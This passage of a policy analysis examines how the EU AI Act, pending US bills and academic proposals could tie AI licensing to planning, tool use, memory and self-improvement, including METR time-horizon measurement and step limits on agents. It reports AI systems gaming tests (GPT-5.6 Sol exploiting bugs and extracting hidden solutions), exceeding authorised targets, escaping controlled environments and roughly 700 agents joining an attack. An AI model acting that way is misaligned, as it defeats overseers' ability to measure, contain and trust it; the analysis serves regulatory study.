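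The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must take into account, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. Another criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

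Annex XIII lists autonomy and tools among several factors to weigh, but not long-range planning, memory or self-improvement. It sets no level of autonomy that puts a model in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission could designate a model with few tools because it had a very large number of business users. Self-improvement comes up in the Act's introductory passage on systemic risks, which mentions models copying themselves or training other models. Such passages help people interpret the Act but create no duties.

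The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Designation is not a licence, because the developer can start selling the model before the Commission agrees that it has done these things. The Commission can later fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The lack of prior approval matters most for a model that is dangerous on release, because a recall can't undo an attack and may not recover copies of published weights.

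The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, uses the four capabilities much more fully. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its safety chapter lists model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, including autonomy, learning new tasks adaptively, and "long-term planning, forecasting, or strategising". Separate entries cover self-improvement, the automation of AI research, and tool use, including operating a computer through its ordinary interface. The list has no separate entry for long-term memory.

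Signatories must consider these capabilities when they identify a model's risks. For each risk, they define tiers based on what a model can do and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They commit not to go ahead if the risk exceeds that level. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to complete a certain share of the company's own research tasks needs tighter security. The company chooses that share itself, and no official grants permission when the model reaches it.

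The Code shows that regulators and companies can agree on a fairly complete list of the relevant capabilities. It is weaker evidence that the list would work in licence conditions. "Long-term planning" is a useful heading for a risk assessment even if two companies understand it a little differently, but the wording would have to be much tighter if one of them could lose its licence over the difference. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign remain subject to the Act, but have to show in some other way that they comply.

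### S. 2938: compulsory testing, with licensing to follow

Of the three main American bills, S. 2938 leaves the decision on licensing for later. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for advanced models in a September 2023 framework. Two years later, Hawley introduced S. 2938 for both of them. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ask the department what form of regulation should follow.

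The bill defines an advanced AI system by the compute used to train it, and CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers above the threshold would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

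This resembles a licence, except that a model doesn't have to pass anything. To deploy a model under the Senate text, a developer must take part in the programme and supply what the secretary asks for. The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the developer could still release the model if the report was alarming. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. A company that kept a model for its own researchers would have to join the programme, but the ban on deployment wouldn't stop it from using the model.

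The bill would use capabilities mainly to inform later rules. Within 360 days of its passage, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The plan would draw on test results in areas including self-replication, deception of operators, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development. The last of these is close to self-improvement. Congress could then base capability conditions on this evidence. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

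S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence. According to CongressDocket, the definition involves long periods of autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill also includes the system's potential capacity to modify or enhance its own functions. The definition thus combines planning, or something close to it, with self-improvement, much as Aguirre combines his three properties. But meeting it would place no additional duties on a developer. The programme would help Congress judge how likely such a system was and prepare options for controlling its development, which could include nationalisation.

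There is a good case for this order, because the bill would collect evidence before anyone wrote conditions on capabilities that are hard to measure. But the process would be slow. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme and most of another year to make its recommendations, and Congress would then have to pass a second law. A developer could train and release more than one generation of models in the meantime.

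### The FRONTIER Act: the developer sets the line

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) lets developers choose the capability thresholds. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as a broadly trained and adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the limit by moving much of the training to a later stage.

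The main duties also depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" only if, over the previous 36 months, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory with almost no customers could therefore spend $3 billion, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still not count as large.

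A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to identify the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". It would also have to cover how the developer decides whether to release the model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework.

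The House text limits what a developer can ignore because the text itself defines catastrophic risk. It covers the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The last two harms are why planning and tool use are worrying. A developer might therefore decide to measure planning, though the bill lists harms rather than capabilities.

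One developer might treat a model's ability to work alone for a week as a warning sign, while another with a similar model might wait until it had broken out of a test. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. These regulations could narrow the difference and could in principle require developers to test for planning or self-improvement, though the definitions don't oblige the Under Secretary to include such tests.

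The bill also treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and likelihood of both. A very capable agent could therefore meet the standard by being very useful. Under a capability condition, whether the extra duty applied would not depend on the agent's usefulness.

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be as dangerous as one the bill already covers, but the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to include it without a new statute. A trigger based on capabilities would still cover that model.

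The FRONTIER Act would license the independent verification organisations that assess very large developers, but the developers themselves would not need a licence to train or release a model. A separate clause on "substantial modification" would require risks to be considered again after significant changes, such as a new feature.

California's SB 53, which is already law, has a similar structure to the FRONTIER Act. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and large developers set and publish their own capability thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would therefore depart less from existing American law than its length suggests.

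### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a licence and a ban

The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to a full licensing regime, though it calls the licence a charter. Developers would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before beginning development and get final approval before public deployment.

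Whether a developer needs a licence depends on training compute. Stan writes that an official summary of the bill defines advanced AI systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the figure in the other two bills. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The threshold would therefore cover models well behind the present frontier, at least until the department's head changed it.

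The pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Senate has to confirm the head of a cabinet department, and the department would need many people with rare technical skills. Opponents could prolong the pause by delaying appointments, and difficulty in hiring could also prolong it. Developers would therefore have a strong interest in getting the department running quickly.

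Sanders and Casar's bill refers to capabilities in two prohibitions. One is the permanent ban on superintelligence, whose definition changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The summary they published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. An agent that did a wide range of office work exactly as well as people might have been illegal under the earlier wording but not under the later one.

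The other half of the definition still covers systems able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Associated Press reporting on the bill as introduced. Planning therefore counts only if it could lead to disaster, which excludes the bookkeeping agent's plan for October, however good it was. This trigger is much narrower than one based on planning in general, but a regulator could not test for the capability directly without creating the danger.

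The other prohibition concerns what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar described the prohibition as a ban on systems that display these characteristics. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

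It is less clear what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. According to Stan, the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests closer monitoring. But in the Orlando Advocate release, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to replace humans in developing new AI. According to the same release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts fit together most naturally if a system with a precursor characteristic would be unlawful until its developer had removed that characteristic.

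If that reading is right, self-improvement would not be a licence condition under the bill, because no precautions would earn a developer permission for it. The breadth of the wording then matters a great deal, because it could cover existing systems. Existing chat models can deceive people in some circumstances, and the bookkeeping agent that wrote a program to match receipts had, in a loose sense, modified its own functions. Recursive self-improvement without human input is a much narrower category than any ability to modify functions. A court would follow the statute's wording rather than Casar's description of it.

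The sponsors' one-page summary and press release mention neither tool use nor long-term memory. So of the four capabilities, the bill clearly uses self-improvement, and it uses planning only where planning could lead to catastrophe.

The department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous existing system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets. The prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, if they broke the law recklessly. That gives some protection to an engineer who made an honest mistake about what a model could do, though probably less to an executive who never ordered the tests.

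Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

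Two other American bills are narrower, as their titles suggest. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act concerns one of the four capabilities, and the AI Kill Switch Act concerns a single safeguard.

### Other countries, and Congress after the November elections

China has something closer to prior approval than the EU does. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators can keep a chat service off the market until they are satisfied with it. But these requirements depend on the service's possible effect on the public, and the assessment focuses heavily on content. A developer that kept a self-improving model inside the company would fall outside these rules because it would not be offering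 a public service.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of compute. It doesn't require developers to get a licence either. Governments have so far regulated very capable models, and China has made companies wait, but no government seems to have made the wait depend on planning, tools, memory or self-improvement.

The November 2026 elections have improved the prospects for an American law, but perhaps not by much. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, is still in committee.

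The new majority takes office on 3 January 2027. Every bill that hasn't become law lapses that day, so sponsors will have to reintroduce S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill, and could change the thresholds or wording. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Common Dreams reports that he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

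Voters may not have given Congress clear instructions on whether self-improving AI models should need a licence. Landes notes that communities voted on about 45 ballot measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. But the voters' main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

A milder bill is more likely to attract both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after agents had escaped from controlled environments. In the Senate, a Republican and a Democrat already sponsor compulsory testing. Obernolte's party is more likely to accept a bill that lets companies set their own thresholds than one that creates a cabinet department. Either kind of bill could become law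 without any licence conditions based on the four capabilities.

| Document | Status | Trigger | Wording closest to the four capabilities | Duty or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law in force | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Level of autonomy; access to tools | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and keep it secure; no licence |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signing the Code, for models with systemic risk | Long-term planning; tool use; self-improvement; automated AI research | Consider these as sources of risk and set capability tiers |
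| S. 2938, U.S. Senate | Pending bill | Over 10^26 operations | Autonomous decision-making; automated AI development | Join federal testing before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House of Representatives | Pending bill | Over 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Evading control; harmful conduct without human oversight | Publish and follow a framework with the developer's own capability thresholds |
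| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar | Pending bill | At least 10^25 operations for a charter; capabilities for the bans | Planning and executing humanity's disempowerment; modifying own functions | Obtain a charter and approval before deployment; superintelligence banned |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | Proposal, 2024 | Exceptional capability, with no fixed threshold | Autonomy in key social roles | License development; halt it if worrying capabilities appear |
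| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Proposal, 2024 | Tiers of concern, at first based heavily on compute | No separate trigger for each of the four | Obtain a permit for systems in the higher tiers |
| ControlAI's plan, with similar measures in *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP for training; over 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | AI improving AI; access to outside networks | Obtain training, compute and application licences; four kinds of system banned |
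| Aguirre's tiers | Proposal, 2025 | Strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence; a compute cap | Autonomy, which includes planning and acting | Register, then obtain approval before training; systems above the cap banned |

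## Can general planning be defined and measured?

A law could define "planning" as an internal process in which a system compares possible courses of action before choosing one, as success at long tasks by any method, or as how long a system acts without a person checking it. A system can easily rank high on one of these and low on another. A chess program compares millions of lines of play, but a person may still have to approve every move. The joinery firm's agent runs alone for the whole of October, although most of its jobs would take a bookkeeper only a few minutes.

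### What an inspector can observe

The *Science* article's definition of a long-term planning agent depends on the system's internal process, which an inspector can sometimes check by reading the code. For example, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents in which a separate program searches through possible steps, using a language model for parts of the work. That program would be visible in the source code. But a language model can also plan inside its trained network, with no planning routine in the code for an inspector to find.

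Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because an inspector who finds no written plan can't conclude that the model had no plan. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which OpenAI's flagship model had to answer without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). The model probably solved about half of the problems that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the tests were nearly too easy to give a confident figure. The researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

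*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes using probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a network as it runs. Developers would train a probe on examples of, say, an agent persisting with a goal. They could then use it to score the agent's persistence, or adjust those numbers to lower it. A regulator could in principle set a ceiling on such scores for each industry. But the method still needs testing on real agents, and even if it worked perfectly, it would measure a system's agency rather than how far ahead it plans.

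Success at long tasks is easier to observe, because a tester can set the tasks and mark the results. Unsupervised action is easier still, because the harness can record every command and every human approval, and an inspector can use those logs to count the commands between approvals.

### How METR measures success at long tasks

The best-known measure of success at long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do it.

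METR first measures how long each task takes people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length would be two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.

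An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR tries the model on a small practice set and picks a harness that suits it, so the result measures the model and harness together. METR runs the agent six times on each task, scores the runs automatically and has people review any that look like cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones, and each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. Let p be the chance of success, t the length of the task, and h the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then

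ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log2(h / t)

where b is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% success, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or 1.386. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying that by b gives about 0.92, which corresponds to a 71% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the same curve gives about 43%.

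A slope of 0.4 is shallow, which is a problem for a legal threshold. Near the middle of the curve, a rise in success from 45% to 55% doubles the horizon, so a few broken tasks could greatly change a system's measured horizon. The shallow slope also makes very high success rates hard to use. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because an accurate one would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

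Despite its name, a "time horizon" measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short jobs also do not add up to a long one, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the joinery agent's work in October is closer to several hundred small tasks than to one month-long task.

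A 50% horizon can average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for dangerous uses, where an agent may need to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 43% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in five tries about 94% of the time. The GPT-5 result suggests that repetition helps much less, because the agent fails some tasks every time.

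### Testing an eight-hour line

Suppose a statute required outside testing for any system with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. A legislator might choose eight hours because it is the length of a working day.

Opus 4.5 would have been hard to classify under an eight-hour threshold. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. Eight hours (480 minutes) is well inside that interval. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and by October its data file gave about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.5 was probably below the threshold, but neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have proved it.

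Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, would have been no easier to classify. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best estimate is now on the other side of the line, but the interval still includes the line. David Rein of METR has written, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

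The published interval leaves out some of the error. It mostly reflects the choice of tasks, which METR (2026) says often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The human timings are also uncertain, because METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous author, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The table applies each of these errors to the January figure for Opus 4.5.

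| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Opus 4.5, starting from 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks (METR) | Often a factor of 2 either way | 160 to 640 |
| Choice of curve (METR) | Down by up to 35% | As low as 208 |
| Failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | Up by 28% to 47% | 410 to 470 |
| Systematic error in human times, as large as the spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | A factor of 2.3 either way | 139 to 736 |

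Two of the four could move Opus 4.5 across the threshold without any change in the model. A third brings it within ten minutes of the threshold. A developer facing an expensive duty would hire a statistician, who would have many grounds to dispute the measurement.

An 80% line would be worse, because reasonable alternative curves can double the 80% horizon, according to METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, so small changes in performance there would move it a long way. The finding also means that the 71% in the worked example, which comes from the fitted curve, may not match the true success rate on one-hour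 tasks.

Cheating can make the measurement unreliable whichever curve is used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it considered none of these reliable. The hypothetical eight-hour line would have covered Sol under all three estimates, but a 40-hour line would have covered it only under the two higher ones. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more would look less capable and might escape the duty. The statute or the regulator would therefore have to set the scoring rule before anyone ran the test.

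The old task set also had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, out of 228, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That account is third-hand and doesn't give an interval. If it is roughly right and refers to the 50% level, Astra's time horizon is about five times the eight-hour line, and no single error in the table would bring it below that line.

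### What "general" adds

These figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A law about general planning would also have to cover work such as finding new premises or running a recruitment round. METR found similar growth in other fields but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system could have a horizon of a week in one field and ten minutes in another.

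Even within AI research, the choice of tasks greatly affects the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. In October the figure was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing code for the software that serves models to users. Leading AI agents that autumn may therefore have been far above an eight-hour threshold on METR's tasks and far below it on OpenAI's.

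Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, partly because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. He is probably right about ordinary office work. But his evidence depends on companies' estimates of their own tasks, and some of the harms that concern regulators involve work that is more like the benchmark tasks. Breaking into a computer, for example, is a software task with a fairly clear test of success.

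METR's update does include some work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A regulator could set similar tasks in recruitment or business strategy, but people would have to mark them, and a developer could dispute the marks. Lee notes that people at work may disagree about whether someone has done a task well, or even about what the task is.

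"General" is testable only if a statute names the fields and also states how many a system must pass. Suppose it names six, with a test in each that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and suppose the errors are independent. If "general" means passing the eight-hour line in every field, a system that truly does so would pass all six tests only 26% of the time. If it means passing in any one field, a system that is below the line in all six would have a 74% chance of passing at least one test. Requiring four of the six would give the right answer 90% of the time for the first system and 98% for the second. Real errors would be less independent, because all six tests would use similar methods.

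### Osogami's limit on unsupervised steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes regulating how long an agent can act by itself. He assumes that designers have removed any action that could cause a catastrophe on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is harmless in normal conditions, so the danger comes from long sequences of actions. A regulator would therefore let an agent take T steps in a row only after seeing good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk.

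In the formal version, the world starts in a state s0. The agent takes an action a0, which leads with some probability to a new state s1, and so on until the T-th action leads to sT. Conventional safety research tries to rule out actions that lead to dangerous states. Osogami objects that nobody can observe the full state of the world, or list the states that precede a global catastrophe. He judges the sequence of actions (a0, a1, …, aT−1) by itself, and asks whether it would be safe from any starting state that normally occurs. A sequence is "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. The rule is then:

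If all sequences of length T − 1 are strongly acceptable, all sequences of length T are acceptable.

The agent may then run for T steps at a time. If it does so for long enough without trouble, the regulator can treat length T as strongly acceptable and raise the limit to T + 1.

The rule depends on the assumption that risk changes gradually. Let g(z) be the risk of a sequence z, on a scale where anything up to zero is acceptable. Osogami assumes that g never differs between two sequences by more than the distance between them. If a familiar sequence has a safety margin of ε, meaning that g is −ε or lower, every sequence within a distance of ε is also acceptable. If distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, this gives the one-step rule. The regulator could choose a different distance, and much of the law's strictness would depend on that choice. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would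 take 900 separate increases under the one-step rule, but could take just one on a logarithmic scale, like the one Osogami uses to illustrate compute limits.

Collecting enough evidence would also be hard. After n runs without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show a risk below one in a million, an agent would need about three million disaster-free runs at each new length. Testing every possible sequence is impractical, because an agent with only 20 permitted actions has about ten trillion sequences of ten steps. Osogami accepts that his assumptions need empirical support. He intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy and offers it as a baseline for further research.

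#### Actions of unequal weight

The joinery agent might read 200 emails and then pay £40,000 to a fraudster. A plain count would record 200 steps for the reading and one for the payment. Osogami proposes counting only actions with a real effect outside the system, such as calls to other software, and setting different limits for different types of agent. This solves the problem with the emails, but not the problem of a single call that pays sixty invoices, or of an agent that writes a program and runs it as one "action".

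Developers would define the actions and how to count them, subject to the regulator's review. Osogami argues that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check that each is safe. That rule would close the loophole, but taken literally it would keep almost every coding agent off the market, because they run arbitrary code. It suits the joinery agent, with its short list of permitted actions, much better than the agents that worry Cohen and Bengio.

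#### Work split among agents

A developer could also stay under the limit by dividing a job among several agents. Osogami would then represent the combined actions of all the agents working towards a shared goal as a graph and apply the same rule to the graph's size. A program that coordinates the agents can keep the count, but agents that work as equals would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

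The Hugging Face incident was close to that unsolved case. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, so it would have had no reason to add up their steps. With a limit of 100 steps each, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack could have taken 70,000 steps in total without breaking the rule. A regulator could cap the total steps taken by all the agents that a licence holder runs at once, but that would treat 700 bookkeeping agents working for unrelated customers like a coordinated group.

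#### Token approvals

When an agent reaches its limit, Osogami would let it consult a person and continue under careful supervision. The law would need to define "careful", because otherwise a click from someone who hadn't read anything would restart the count. Suppose the joinery agent takes 600 external actions a month with a limit of 20. The owner has to approve it 30 times, and by the second week she may well be approving every request without reading it. The law could recognise an approval only if the person had seen the actions and had the time and authority to refuse. Logs would give some evidence of this, since someone who accepted all of 3,000 requests, at two seconds each, probably wasn't supervising the agent.

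### Which definition could carry a duty

Nobody can yet measure internal planning in a language model well enough for a licence to depend on it. A regulator could ask developers to disclose any separate planning software they have written, but those who let the model do the planning would have nothing to disclose.

The law could base a duty on a limit on unsupervised action now, if it applied the limit to narrow agents and named the actions covered. For example, a licence could allow the joinery agent ten payments, or £5,000 in total, before a person reviewed them. The harness can enforce that limit and an inspector can check it exactly. It is less certain how well the limit tracks danger, and Osogami himself does not treat length as a direct measure of risk. The limit also would not identify which systems need a licence, because even a weak model can run unsupervised for a month.

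The time horizon is better suited to that job, provided the law specifies the fields and allows for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction. An eight-hour threshold would then become a band from four to sixteen hours. Systems below the band would have no extra duty, systems above it would have the full duty, and systems within it might need a second test by a different laboratory. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would both have fallen within the band.

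Horizons have been doubling about every four months, so an error of a factor of two makes the duty begin about four months early or late. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single measurement. A four-month error is tolerable for a duty to run an extra round of testing, but not for a criminal penalty.

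The speed of progress is a bigger problem for the line itself. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. By May 2026 METR had added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at sixteen hours or more, so the frontier had crossed almost the whole band in half a year. A line that separated today's leading models from their successors might have to be set at a working month, or 160 hours. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 24,000 hours, about twelve years of full-time expert work, for every field the law named. If the frontier is now at 40 hours and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 160 hours in about eight months.

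## Can tool use and long-term memory be defined and measured?

Most of a model's ability to plan comes from training, but a customer can add a tool or a memory to a finished model in an afternoon. The joinery firm's software supplier added one tool and one memory.

This makes tools and memory easier to regulate in one way. The harness has to give the model a list of the tools it can call, so an inspector can read the same list and open the notes folder. It is harder to decide which tools and memories should trigger extra duties, and which company should be responsible for them.

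### Access, permission and skill

A law that mentions "tool use" could be about whether a system has a tool, has permission to use it, or uses it well.

Suppose the supplier gives the agent a bank key that works for any payment, then gives the model a written instruction to pay only the forty merchants on a list. The agent has permission to pay only those merchants but could pay anyone with a bank account. If the bank's software enforced the list, the agent could pay only the forty merchants. A licence condition should probably be based on what the software would allow the agent to do, since a written instruction protects the firm only if the model obeys it.

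OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of that obedience, based on the Hugging Face incident, which measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though the test is OpenAI's own. Even 300 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of 1%, and a regulator might not accept a model that broke its payment limit in one run in a hundred.

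Testers can measure a system's skill with a tool by giving it the same tasks with and without the tool. But a duty that applied only to skilled systems would miss some ordinary losses, because an unskilled agent with access to a bank account can lose money as fast as a skilled one. Access to the tool is therefore the better trigger for duties meant to prevent such losses. Skill matters more for harms such as cyberattacks, which an incompetent agent couldn't carry out.

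### Grading tools by their effects

Even a calculator is a tool, so a licence condition has to distinguish between tools. A regulator could grade them by what they can change in the outside world.

| Tool | What it can change outside the system | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Nothing | There is nothing to undo |
| Web search | Very little, though search terms can reveal private information | Not once the information is out |
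| Code execution | Anything that the computer running the code can reach | It depends on what the code reached |
| Payments | Who has the money | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Control of machines | Physical objects, and the people near them | Often not |

Code execution is the hardest tool to classify because its possible effects depend on the computer it runs on. A program can do little more than calculate on a sealed computer with no network connection, but it can send payments or operate machines if the computer has internet access and stored passwords.

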